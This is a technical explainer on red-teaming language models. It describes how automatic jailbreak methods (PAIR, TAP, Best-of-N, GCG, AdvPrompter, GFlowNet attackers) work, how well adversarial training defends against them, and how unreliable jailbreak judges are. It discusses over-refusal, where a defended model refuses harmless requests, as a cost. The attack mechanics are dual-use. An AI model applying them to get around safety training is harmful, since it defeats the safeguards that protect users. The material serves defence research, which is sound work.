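# Adversarial training on automatically generated jailbreaks, and whether it protects against white-box gradient attacks

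## Jailbreaks, automatic attackers and adversarial training

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce harmful content that its developer trained it to refuse. One defence is adversarial training, in which the developer collects jailbreaks that work on the model, pairs each with a safe response, and trains the model further on the pairs. People used to write jailbreaks by hand, but programs now write most of them, since hand-writing is slow and training needs a large supply. How much the training protects the model depends on whether the next attacker uses the same program, uses a different one, or has the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and can use them to search for remaining weaknesses.

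A language model first learns to continue text from a huge collection of writing, much of it scraped from the internet, and picks up dangerous knowledge in the process. Developers then train it on examples and ratings of good behaviour so that it politely refuses harmful requests. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in the Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, list this later stage among the defences against misuse and add that the model would also have to withstand jailbreaks. Removing the dangerous knowledge would be better, they write, but so far nobody has managed it well. Refusal training makes a harmful answer unlikely for requests worded roughly like those in the training data, but the model keeps the dangerous knowledge, and an unusual enough prompt can make the harmful answer likely again.

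Newer models refuse plain harmful requests more reliably than the models researchers first tried most jailbreaks on. But Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI*, ran nine attacks against two small open models, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and concluded that good behaviour on plain requests does not imply robustness to prompts designed to get around refusals.

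Attackers differ in how much access they have to the target model. A black-box attacker sees only the model's responses, as any chatbot customer does. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can use them to compute gradients, which measure how the model's output would change with a tiny change to its input. When a company publishes a model's weights, everyone has white-box access to it. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) also describes an intermediate case, in which the attacker sees the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words but not its weights.

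Someone with a model's weights can train its refusals away, which is a cruder method than any jailbreak. Yi and colleagues describe an experiment in which training on 100 harmful examples for an hour on one graphics processor made safety-trained models much easier to jailbreak. White-box jailbreaks are therefore mainly useful for testing defences. Shah and colleagues recommend giving a developer's own testers extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the defences, because a real attacker may put in far more effort than they do. Access to gradients is another such advantage.

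### Where automatic jailbreaks come from

One family of methods uses a second language model as the attacker. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR, in which the attacker model writes a prompt, receives the target's reply and a score, and rewrites the prompt. PAIR often finds a jailbreak in fewer than twenty queries. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) introduced TAP, which adds branching (several rewrites at each step) and pruning (dropping the weak ones). These changes raised success against GPT-4 from 60% to 90% with fewer queries.

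Both methods are black-box, and both produce readable prose. Such prose has low perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, so a filter that blocks gibberish will let it through. The prompts also reflect the model that wrote them and its instructions. Chao and colleagues gave PAIR's attacker model three sets of instructions, based on logical appeal, endorsement by an authority and role-play, so a defender who trains on PAIR's output will mostly be training on those styles. Researchers can also train the attacker itself, as in AdvPrompter (2024).

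Attacks that vary a prompt at random need no attacker model. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) randomly scrambled letters, switched capitals and altered characters in harmful requests, and sent new variations until the target gave a harmful answer or they reached 10,000 tries. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of 2024, gave harmful answers to 0.6% of the requests when asked once in plain words, 41% with 100 random variations, and 78% with 10,000. When the researchers sent a successful prompt again, it worked only about one time in five.

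Why persistence pays is a matter of simple probability. If each variation of a request has a chance *p* of success, and the tries are independent, then the chance that at least one of *N* tries succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^N .$$

A request that gets through one time in a thousand has a 63% chance of getting through at least once in a thousand tries. If a defence cuts that rate to one in ten thousand, the attacker needs ten times as many tries for the same chance of success, which may be only a minor obstacle for an automatic attacker.

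Real requests differ in *p*, so the measured curve is an average over easy and hard ones, and researchers disagree about its shape. Hughes and colleagues fitted a power law to the success rate over the first 1,000 tries and used it to predict the rate for text prompts at 10,000, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues from experiments on five open models that no clean power law exists, because the exponent drifts as *N* grows. Most of those experiments added random noise to the model's internal representation of the words, though a check with scrambled characters gave the same structure. The success rate keeps rising on either account, but the shape of the curve determines how well a test with a hundred tries can predict the result of an attack with a million.

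### Gradient search: how GCG works

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the white-box attack researchers most often use to test defences. The attacker leaves the harmful request unchanged and adds a suffix, typically 20 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). The search then changes the suffix token by token until the target model complies. The final suffix usually looks like nonsense.

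A search needs a number to push down. The obvious candidate, the probability of a complete harmful answer, is awkward, because many different answers would do and the attacker would have to write one out in advance. Zou and colleagues aimed at the opening instead. A reply that starts by agreeing and repeating the request tends to carry on in the same vein. So the loss, the quantity that GCG minimises, is the negative log-probability of an agreeing opening, given the whole prompt:

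$$\mathcal{L}(\text{prompt}) = -\log p(\text{agreeing opening} \mid \text{prompt}).$$

The probability of the opening is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. If the model would open that way one time in a thousand, the loss is 6.9; if it would do so half the time, the loss is 0.69. Even when the loss is low, the model can start by agreeing and then refuse, so someone still has to check the full response to confirm a jailbreak.

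There are too many possible suffixes to try them all. Llama 2, one of the models attacked in the original paper, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a 20-token suffix can take 32,000²⁰ forms, or about 10⁹⁰. GCG changes only one token per step, which leaves 20 × 32,000 = 640,000 choices, still too many to run through the model one at a time.

GCG uses the gradient to rank all 640,000 possible replacements with little computation. At the model's input, each position is in effect a list of 32,000 numbers, with a one for its current token and zeros for all the others. The model turns this list into an embedding, the vector of numbers that represents the token. The arithmetic also works with fractions, so GCG can compute how the loss would change if a position held slightly less of its current token and slightly more of another. A single backward pass through the model gives this slope for every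 token at every position, and the tokens with the most negative slopes are the promising replacements.

These swaps are only promising, because the gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, while a swap replaces the whole token. The loss may not change linearly from one token to the next, so a swap that looked good on the gradient may raise it. The second half of each step therefore tests swaps directly. GCG keeps the 256 best-ranked tokens for each position, or 5,120 swaps in all, and draws 512 of them at random. It runs the model on each of the 512 resulting prompts to get the true loss and adopts the swap with the lowest. Zou and colleagues ran 500 such steps, or 256,000 prompts for one attack.

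A model can look nearly safe under one gradient search and still be vulnerable to a slight variation of it. AutoPrompt, an older method, ranks swaps by gradient and then tests them, as GCG does, but it chooses a single position before each round of tests. With the same number of tests per step, AutoPrompt got Vicuna-7B, an open chat model from 2023, to produce 25% of a set of exact harmful strings, while GCG got it to produce 88%. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the figures were 3% for AutoPrompt and 57% for GCG.

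Zou and colleagues also optimised a single suffix on 25 harmful requests at once, and it then worked on 84% of 100 new requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat. Suffixes optimised on open models also transferred to models that the search never used. With several suffixes tried per request, they succeeded on 86.6% of requests to GPT-3.5, 46.9% to GPT-4 and 2.1% to Claude 2. Success on models outside the search rose during the first half of the search and then began to fall, while the loss on the models used in the search kept falling slowly, because the search was by then fitting the suffix to those models' particular weights.

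### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

The standard statement of adversarial training comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who wrote it for image classifiers. Carried over to jailbreaks, it reads

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{r}\Big[\max_{a \in S}\; L\big(\theta, a(r)\big)\Big].$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, *r* for a harmful request drawn from some collection, and *S* for the set of attacks the defender allows for. An attack *a* turns the request into a jailbreak prompt *a*(*r*). The loss *L* is high when the model is likely to give a harmful response and low when it is likely to give a safe one, which is the opposite of GCG's loss.

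The formula describes two steps, one nested in the other. The inner step, the attack, holds the weights fixed and searches for the allowed prompt on which the model does worst for each request. The outer step, training, changes the weights slightly so that the model does better on those prompts. Then the attack starts over, because the new weights may have new weak spots. Developers usually mix in harmless requests with helpful answers, because otherwise the easiest way to lower the loss is to refuse everything.

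According to Mądry and colleagues, if the loss is small for every attack in *S*, then no attack in *S* will fool the model. This guarantee covers only attacks in *S*, so a model trained against suffixes has no guarantee against role-play. It also requires the inner search to find the worst case, or something close to it.

For language models nobody can meet the second condition. There are 10⁹⁰ possible suffixes and many other ways to phrase a request, so an attacker who finds a bad prompt cannot know whether a worse one exists. Developers instead minimise the loss on the prompts that their chosen attacker can find. This loss can never exceed the true worst case, and it can be far below it. It may fall because the model has become harder to jailbreak in general, or only because it has become harder for this attacker to jailbreak, while other bad prompts that the attacker does not find still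 work. Developers can only distinguish these two cases by testing the model with another attack.

The strongest available attack often takes too much compute to use as the inner search. At 256,000 model runs per request, a single pass of GCG over 1,000 requests takes 256 million runs, and the model's weights will have changed before it finishes. PAIR, as Chao and colleagues ran it, sends at most 90 prompts per request. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) still describes adversarial training with token-by-token attacks as often impractical for this reason. Much of the work on these defences is about finding an inner search that uses little enough compute to repeat and still finds prompts worth training on.

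### Counting successes

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a harmful answer. ASR@k allows *k* attempts per request and counts the request as broken if any of them works. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that researchers often compare rates that do not measure the same thing. They liken comparing one method's one-attempt rate with another's best-of-several rate to comparing three-year survival under one medical treatment with two-year survival under another.

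Zou and colleagues reported that GCG broke Llama-2-7B-Chat on 56% of harmful requests when it optimised a separate suffix for each. Chao and colleagues ran the original code on the same model, also with 500 steps of 512 candidates, and got 2%. The two teams used different requests and different judges (the classifier or model that decides whether a response counts as harmful).

The earliest judges were lists of phrases. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain et al., 2023) printed one, following the GCG paper, that counts an attack as successful if the response contains none of about thirty strings, including "I'm sorry", "illegal" and "Hello!". Nonsense that contains none of these strings therefore counts as a successful jailbreak. Chao and colleagues checked this phrase rule and five other judges against three human annotators on 100 responses.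 The phrase rule flagged 23% of the harmless responses and missed 16% of the jailbreaks. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, flagged only 7% of the harmless responses but missed 47% of the jailbreaks. Chao and colleagues chose Llama Guard because they preferred undercounting jailbreaks to overcounting them. If those error rates carried over, switching from the phrase rule to Llama Guard would lower a measured success rate of 56% to about 32%. The choice of judge can therefore explain a good part of the gap, but far from all of it.

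More recent checks have found large errors. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges with human labels on 596 responses. The classifier that comes with HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, caught 97% of the harmful responses, but about one in six of the responses it flagged was harmless. Three small general-purpose models, prompted to act as judges, rarely flagged a harmless response but caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful ones. Gao's figures imply that humans called about 45% of the responses harmful. On the same responses, the HarmBench classifier would have reported an ASR of 53%, and the three prompted models 36%, 8% and 3%. Gao did not tune the prompts and tested no large commercial model as a judge, so the lowest figure probably doesn't reflect how researchers judge responses in practice. Still, changing only the judge could lower the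 reported ASR from 53% to 8%, a drop large enough to pass for the effect of a strong new defence.

A judge's errors matter more when an attack makes repeated attempts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) collected 6,642 human labels for responses that five attacks had drawn from four open models, and found that four common safety classifiers agreed with the humans little more often than chance. The sample was hard to judge because it included only responses that another automatic judge had already marked as harmful, which left out the plain refusals that any judge gets right. The paper's point about Best-of-N does not depend on this. Each extra attempt gives the judge another chance to flag a harmless response, and after correction for such errors Best-of-N went from the most successful attack in one comparison to the least successful. Hughes and colleagues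 had guarded against the problem by reading every flagged response themselves, which few later studies do. Schwinn and colleagues did not examine adversarially trained models, whose odd ways of refusing may confuse a judge further.

A low ASR can also make a model less useful to ordinary users. Cui and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, define over-refusal as declining to help when a safe and plausible answer is possible, such as when a user asks about Harry Potter's criminal history. Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, wrote harmless prompts that look risky, and the GPT-4 of that year refused 6.4% of them outright. Training against attacks can make over-refusal much more common. Zhang and colleagues trained a version of Llama-3-8B that resisted four kinds of attack on all 40 harmful requests tested, but it scored only 65% on 40 simple harmless queries. A milder version let 4.5% of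 attacks through and stayed about as useful as the defence they had started from. These percentages are rough because each test had only 40 requests, but the first model's lower ASR doesn't make up for its lost usefulness.

Models seem to reject harmless requests partly because of the wording of their training examples. Harmful requests also contain harmless language, and the model learns to refuse in response to that language too. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) calls these harmless parts refusal triggers. In the model's internal representations, harmless requests that it wrongly rejected were closer to these triggers than harmless requests it accepted. Jailbreak prompts contain a lot of such language, so a model trained on a thousand role-play jailbreaks could easily learn to refuse harmless role-play.

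### Three questions about one defence

"Does adversarial training work against jailbreaks?" runs together three questions that need separate experiments:

1. Does the defended model refuse new prompts from the same generator that supplied its training prompts?
2. Does it refuse prompts from a different generator?
3. Does a fresh white-box search, run on the defended weights, still find jailbreaks?

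Testing the model on new prompts from the same generator shows whether it has learned anything beyond the prompts it trained on. A good result is useful, but it is the least one should expect, because the model may have learned only to refuse prompts in that generator's style.

When a model is tested against a different generator from the one it trained on, much depends on how different the two generators are. TAP grew out of PAIR, and Mehrotra and colleagues describe PAIR as roughly a single chain of the tree that TAP explores. Withstanding TAP's prompts is therefore a fairly easy test for a model trained on PAIR's. Best-of-N, which scrambles the letters in its prompts, would be a much harder test.

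A fresh white-box search uses the defended model's own weights and gradients to find new attack prompts. Testing the defended model on GCG suffixes saved from an earlier, undefended version is a much weaker experiment, though both can appear in a results table as "GCG". Chouldechova and colleagues similarly distinguish direct attacks, which the attacker builds on the target system itself, from transfer attacks, which the attacker builds on another system. Since a long search fits the suffix to one set of weights, almost any further training might spoil a saved suffix, whether or not it made the model harder to attack. A fresh attack avoids this problem because the search runs on the new weights. An adaptive attack goes further because the attacker designs it with knowledge of the defence.

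A model that survives the white-box search may still fail the other two tests, because the white-box search is not always the hardest. GCG as usually run tries only short suffixes after an unchanged request, whereas PAIR rewrites the whole request. When Chao and colleagues tested both on the open model Vicuna-13B, GCG succeeded on 56% of the requests, with full access to the weights and about 256,000 queries per request. PAIR succeeded on 88%, and its successful attacks took ten queries on average.

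## AdvPrompter: fine-tuning a model on prompts written by a trained attacker

GCG has to start a new search for every request, which makes it too slow for most training loops. In *AdvPrompter*, Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024) trained a second language model to write the suffixes, so that most of the searching happens while that model trains. Afterwards it writes a suffix for a new request in one or two seconds, whereas the search methods they compared it with needed between twenty minutes and several hours. Generating 2,000 training prompts would take a little over an hour at two seconds each, compared with about four weeks at twenty minutes each.

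AdvPrompter came out of Meta's AI lab in April 2024, and a later version appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. The paper is mainly about an attack. One short section covers the defence, which is about the simplest form of adversarial training, with one round of attack followed by one round of fine-tuning.

### Training the attacker

The generator starts out as the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 without chat training. Given a harmful request, it continues the text with a suffix of up to 30 tokens, which often reads like an extra instruction about format, length or setting. The suffix should make the target model comply, and it should also read like ordinary text. The loss therefore has two parts:

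$$\mathcal{L}(q) = -\sum_{t} \frac{1}{t}\,\log p_{\text{target}}(y_t \mid x, q, y_{<t}) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{t} \log p_{\text{base}}(q_t \mid x, q_{<t}).$$

Here *x* is the request, *q* is the suffix and *y* is an agreeing opening like those GCG targets. The first sum is small when the target model is likely to begin its reply with *y*. Each token in *y* is weighted by 1/*t*, where *t* is its position, because the first words of a reply have the most influence on how it continues. The second sum is small when plain Llama 2 assigns the suffix a high probability, and λ sets how much this readability term counts. GCG's loss has no such term, so its suffixes can turn into gibberish.

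Training the generator directly on this loss is difficult. Tokens are discrete, so gradients cannot pass through a suffix smoothly, and changing one token alters the context for all the later ones. Paulus and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, rewarding the generator for suffixes that work. The generator learned to jailbreak the model on a single request but made no progress on the full set of requests. They suspect that 32,000 possible tokens at each position are too many to explore when so few suffixes earn a reward.

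AdvPrompter's training alternates between a search and ordinary fine-tuning. The search builds a suffix one token at a time. At each position it samples 48 possible next tokens from the generator, adds each to the suffix so far, and computes the resulting loss. It keeps four partial suffixes at a time, picked at random with a preference for low losses, because always taking the best next token often produces a worse suffix. With these settings, a full suffix takes at most about 5,600 evaluations of the target model, compared with the 256,000 that Zou and colleagues used for one GCG attack.

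The generator then trains on suffixes the search has found, drawn from a store of 256 that gives priority to those that produced a jailbreak and had a low loss. This fine-tuning uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's original weights and trains a small set of added ones. The next search samples its 48 candidates from the improved generator, so it finds better suffixes to train on. Early in training, the suffixes were worse than those of AutoDAN, a gradient search that also favours readable text, but they later matched or beat AutoDAN's. Ten passes over the training requests took about 16 hours on two graphics processors when the target had 7 billion parameters.

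This procedure doesn't use the target's gradients. It needs only the probabilities that the target assigns to the words of the agreeing opening, a level of access between black-box and white-box. Paulus and colleagues conclude that gradients are not crucial for finding jailbreaks, especially readable ones, but their results support this only in part. On the training requests for Vicuna-7b, GCG succeeded on 99.1% with one suffix optimised for each request, while AdvPrompter succeeded on 56.7% with one try per request. GCG also led in this comparison on the other five models they attacked. AdvPrompter does better when it writes more suffixes, and with ten tries per request it reached 93.3%.

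### The defence and its first test

For the defence, Paulus and colleagues chose two open models that were easy to jailbreak, Vicuna-7b and Mistral-7b. They used the best generator they had trained against each model to write 2,000 prompts, and paired each prompt with a refusal. Then they fine-tuned the target model on these pairs for one epoch (a single pass through the data), again with low-rank updates. They drew the harmful requests from AdvBench, a set of 520 released with the GCG paper, using 312 for training and 104 for validation.

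| | Vicuna-7b before | Vicuna-7b after | Mistral-7b before | Mistral-7b after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR@1 | 43.3% | 0.9% | 58.7% | 0.0% |
| ASR@6 | 81.8% | 3.8% | 93.3% | 1.9% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 47.1% | 46.9% | 59.4% | 59.1% |

On Vicuna-7b, the attack succeeded on about 85 of the 104 requests before the defence and on four afterwards, with six tries per request. After the defence, the success rates were almost the same on the training requests (3.9% with six tries) as on the validation requests, so the model had not simply memorised which requests to refuse. Zero successes in 104 requests is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%.

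This experiment used the same generator without further training. The generator wrote new suffixes for the validation requests, but it had learned to write them against the undefended model, so this was not a new attack. The defended models had clearly learned to refuse new prompts from the generators that supplied their training data.

It is harder to tell how much of the improvement came from the adversarial prompts, because Paulus and colleagues did not fine-tune a comparison model on refusals of the same requests without suffixes. Vicuna-7b and Mistral-7b started with weak refusal training, so 2,000 plain refusals might already have helped them a good deal. Many of the 2,000 prompts may also have taught the models little. With one suffix per request, the generator jailbroke Vicuna-7b on 62.5% of the training requests, so if the prompts came from those requests and nobody filtered them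 for success, Vicuna-7b already refused roughly 750 of the 2,000.

The side effects are also mostly unknown. The near-constant scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on school and university subjects, show that the models kept their knowledge, but not whether they still helped with harmless requests. The paper mentions only harmful requests paired with refusals in its training data, and it doesn't test for over-refusal. A model that had learned to refuse most requests with a story setting or a word limit could have produced the same results.

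Paulus and colleagues judged attacks with an extended version of the GCG paper's list of refusal phrases. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) found that a similarly simple rule, which judges a response by its opening, greatly overstated GCG's success compared with GPT-4o's judgments. Paulus and colleagues also checked some of their results with StrongREJECT, which has GPT-4 score each response between 0 and 1. AdvPrompter's ASR@10 on Vicuna-7b fell from 87.5% to 72.8%. They write that the attack methods kept the same ranking, which is true with ten tries, but with a single try on Mistral-7b, GCG moved from last place to first.

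The paper gives no StrongREJECT scores for the defended models, where the more worrying error is the opposite one, that the phrase list misses a jailbreak. It prints an example from an undefended model in which the response opens with an apology and then gives the harmful information, and the phrase list marked it as safe. Training on refusals that open with an apology could make such responses more common. They are very unlikely to account for most of the drop from 85 broken requests to four, but a few of the apparent refusals could be of this kind.

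### Retraining the attacker

In a harder test, Paulus and colleagues then continued training the generator against the defended model, using the same alternation of search and fine-tuning. This is a new attack, since the search now scores every candidate token by the defended model's own probabilities. They measured ASR@1 on the validation requests throughout training, and did the same for the original model. The attack was roughly three times less effective on the defended model.

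A third of the original ASR@1 would be roughly 14% on Vicuna-7b and 20% on Mistral-7b, compared with 0.9% and zero with the old generator. So much of the protection in the table disappeared once the attacker could adjust. Adjusting takes little compute, as the original training took less than a day on two processors, and anyone who downloads the defended model has all the access this attack needs.

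The remaining factor of three is still a real gain. If the model had only learned to recognise the old generator's style, the retrained generator would probably have regained its former success rate by writing differently, but it did not, at least within the training it received. Perhaps the model had become more inclined to refuse harmful requests whatever text followed them. Or the generator may have been stuck near its old style and needed longer training, or a new start from plain Llama 2, to find another. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

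A developer could respond by having the retrained generator write another 2,000 prompts, fine-tuning the model again, and repeating the cycle. Paulus and colleagues suggest this but leave it to future work. Later methods, including AdvGame, build on the idea by training the attacker and defender together. In a lay summary for the conference, Paulus and colleagues describe the model after a single cycle as "noticeably harder to fool", and the retraining test supports a claim of about that strength.

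### Why six tries broke fewer requests than expected

The figures for Vicuna-7b before the defence contain a puzzle that helps with reading all such results. One try succeeded on 43.3% of the validation requests. If every try on every request had that same chance, independently of the others, six tries would succeed on

$$1 - (1 - 0.433)^6 = 1 - 0.033 \approx 97\%$$

of them. That would leave three or four of the 104 requests unbroken. The reported ASR@6 was 81.8%, which leaves 19. On Mistral-7b the same calculation gives 99.5%, against 93.3% reported.

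The tries on any one request are independent, because each suffix is a new random sample from the same generator, which gets no feedback from earlier failures. The formula fails because some requests are harder than others, a limit that *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) also points out. If half the requests break every time and the other half never do, the success rate is 50% after one try and still 50% after six, but the formula gives 98% after six. For a given average success rate at one try, the formula gives the highest possible ASR@6, and the real value reaches it only when every request has the same chance of breaking.

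So the generator kept failing on much the same requests with Vicuna-7b, and further tries on the easy ones added nothing. Similarity among its samples may be part of the reason. For some requests the paper prints several suffixes, which often begin with the same words and so are likely to work or fail together.

Two success rates are not enough to determine how hard the hard requests were. Both figures fit if about 17% of the requests never break and each of the others breaks on 52% of tries. They also fit if the requests' chances of breaking on each try are spread fairly evenly between zero and one, with low chances a little more common than high ones. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses the second description, modeling the chances with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between zero and one. The two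 descriptions give the same ASR at one try and at six, but with 100 tries per request, the ASR would be 83% under the first and about 99% under the second.

There is some evidence for the first kind of pattern. Paulus and colleagues found that success on Vicuna-7b levelled off after about ten tries. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes a similar split in Best-of-N attacks on other models, where some requests succeeded on nearly every draw and a large share never succeeded in 100 draws. A single Beta distribution could not fit those results, so the paper adds a separate group of requests with no chance of success. As *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains, an attacker's success rate over very many tries depends on how many requests have a tiny chance of succeeding on each try, and a test with six tries reveals little about those requests.

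The paper does not report how the retrained generator does with more tries, but the formula also gives an upper limit here. If the generator succeeds on about 14% of requests with one try, it would succeed on at most 60% with six, and on fewer if its failures are again concentrated on certain requests. The range from 14% to 60% is wide, but even its low end is far above the 3.8% in the table.

Another attacker may still succeed easily on requests where AdvPrompter always fails. GCG with a separate suffix for each request jailbroke the same undefended Vicuna-7b on 99.1% of the training requests, including nearly all of those on which AdvPrompter had failed in ten tries.

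### Why GCG remains an open question

Write *G* for the prompts that the generator is likely to produce and *S* for all possible strings. With *L* as the defender's loss from the min-max formula,

$$\max_{a \in G} L\big(\theta, a(r)\big) \;\le\; \max_{a \in S} L\big(\theta, a(r)\big),$$

because every prompt in *G* is also in *S*. The generator's best attack is therefore only a lower bound on the best attack there is. Fine-tuning on the generator's prompts pushes the left side down, but the right side may come down with it, stay where it was or even rise.

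Results on Llama-2-7B-Chat show how loose such a bound can be. AdvPrompter succeeded on 7.7% of the test requests with ten tries each. When Paulus and colleagues first trained the generator on suffixes found against Vicuna-13b, and then trained it against Llama 2 as before, the figure rose to 46.1%. *ProAdvPrompter* (Di, He and colleagues, 2025) improved the generator's training further and reached 99.68% with ten tries. Llama 2's weights were the same throughout, so testing with only the first generator would have made the model look fairly safe.

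GCG also gives only a lower bound on a model's vulnerability, and sometimes a poor one. Zou and colleagues' single suffix worked on most new requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, but in the AdvPrompter experiments, GCG suffixes of the same kind succeeded on only 2.1% of the test requests to that model, even with ten tries. Such a result depends at least as much on the particular attack run as on the model.

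Researchers knew this problem from image classifiers. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) argued that testing against a particular attack only approximates the worst case, and that training may improve results on the test without improving the worst case. They called this obscurity to an adversary, meaning that the weak spots remain but that particular attack no longer finds them. Using gradient-free attacks, they reduced the accuracy of several published defences to nearly zero. The roles are reversed for AdvPrompter, where the defence was trained against a gradient-free search, so the obvious next test is a search that uses gradients.

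The two attackers also produce very different suffixes. Paulus and colleagues measured the suffixes' perplexity under plain Llama 2 and, for attacks on Vicuna-7b, found values of 12 for AdvPrompter and about 91,000 for GCG. A perplexity of 12 means that each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a random pick from 12 equally likely options. Llama 2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so a perplexity of 91,000 means that GCG's tokens were, on average, less probable than if the model had assigned every token equal probability.

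These differences multiply over a whole suffix. A 20-token suffix with a perplexity of 12 has a probability of about 10⁻²², which is normal for any specific sentence of that length. At a perplexity of 91,000, the probability is about 10⁻⁹⁹. AdvPrompter's generator began as the same Llama 2 model that produced these probabilities, and its training favoured readable suffixes, so it would practically never write a GCG suffix. The 2,000 training prompts almost certainly contained nothing like one.

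A filter that blocks high-perplexity text catches GCG suffixes. A company that runs the model on its own servers could therefore rely on training to stop readable attacks and on the filter to stop the rest. But when the weights are public, an attacker can run the model without the filter. Gradient searches can also produce readable text. AutoDAN's suffixes on Vicuna-7b had a perplexity of around 80, and when AutoDAN optimised one for each request, it succeeded on 92.7% of the training requests. A filter set to let ordinary prompts through is unlikely to stop many of those suffixes.

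There is still reason to expect some protection against GCG, because both attacks leave the harmful request unchanged, add a suffix, and try to make the model more likely to open its response by agreeing. A model that has learned to refuse based on the request, and to give less weight to what follows it, should resist both. But fine-tuning can also lower the success rate by making the model react to readable suffixes like those it saw in training, and a string of nonsense tokens would not trigger that reaction. A model may well learn some of each, in which case a fresh GCG attack would succeed less often or need more steps, but would not fail altogether.

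In their 2024 text, including the appendices, Paulus and colleagues report testing the defended models only with the old generator and the retrained one, not with GCG or AutoDAN. They use GCG only as a rival attack on undefended models. The abstract of the ICML version doesn't mention testing defended models with GCG or AutoDAN either, and it calls training on AdvPrompter's suffixes "a promising strategy" for making models more robust. Later work on distributional adversarial training measured how training on a generator's prompts alone affects GCG's success rate.

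## Training on one prompt generator and testing with another

Paulus and colleagues attacked their defended models only with AdvPrompter, the same generator that produced the training prompts. To test whether protection carries over to other generators, researchers fine-tune several copies of one target model, each on a different generator's prompts, and attack every copy with every generator. They put the results in a table with one row per defence and one column per attack. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) call this method the cross-attack framework in *Stable-GFlowNet*.

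The cells where the row and column use the same generator repeat AdvPrompter's first test. The other cells show how much of the protection carries over to a different generator. The table also needs a row for the undefended target, because some attacks may fail even without the defence.

The generators in these experiments were mostly trained against the original target and were not retrained against each defended copy. This makes the test easier for the defense to pass than the one in which Paulus and colleagues retrained AdvPrompter. Most of these generators also write the whole prompt, including the harmful request. Their success rate is the share of generated prompts that get a harmful answer, so a generator can raise it by choosing requests that the target answers easily.

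### Sampling prompts in proportion to a reward

The surest way for an attacker trained by reinforcement learning to earn its reward is to find one prompt that works and repeat it. In *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) found this with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning method. Its attacker wrote nearly the same prompt every time, so its output would make a poor training set. The prompt worked 98% of the time on Gemma-2b-it, the small Google model the attacker had trained against, but never on nine of ten other models.

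Lee and colleagues instead trained the attacker as a generative flow network (GFlowNet), which aims to write each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward. If one prompt earns twice the reward of another, the generator should write it twice as often, where ordinary reinforcement learning would drift towards writing only the better one. The reward is

$$R(x) = \exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\log p_{\text{harm}}(x,y)\big]\Big)\cdot p_{\text{ref}}(x)^{1/\gamma}.$$

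Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is the target's response, and *p*<sub>harm</sub> is a safety classifier's probability that the response is harmful. The second factor, *p*<sub>ref</sub>, is the probability of the prompt under the attacker model before this training, and it keeps the prompts readable. The constants β and γ set how sharply each factor counts. Training minimises

$$\big(\log Z + \log p_\theta(x) - \log R(x)\big)^2,$$

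where *p*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*) is the generator's probability of writing *x*, and *Z* is a learned number that stands for the sum of the rewards of all possible prompts. The loss is zero for every prompt only when *p*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*) = *R*(*x*)/*Z*, which is sampling in proportion to the reward.

Proportional sampling can still be very uneven. Lee and colleagues set β to 0.1, which raises the classifier's probability to the tenth power, so a prompt that scores 0.9 counts about a thousand times as much as one that scores 0.45. The readability factor can matter far more. Two of their example prompts had similar classifier scores but log-probabilities of −83 and −26, so a perfect GFlowNet would generate the second about 10²⁵ times as often.

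They therefore added a second stage. They kept every prompt from the first stage that passed a minimum on both scores, and trained a new copy of the attacker to imitate these prompts, weighting each equally. On Gemma-2b-it this raised the success rate from 12% to 85%, and the prompts stayed varied.

Lee and colleagues fine-tuned six copies of Gemma-2b-it, each to refuse 1,024 prompts from a different generator. The two-stage GFlowNet's prompts succeeded 85% of the time on the original model and 4% of the time on the copy trained on that generator's prompts. Training on the other generators' prompts gave almost no protection against it, with success rates of 81% to 92% on those five copies.

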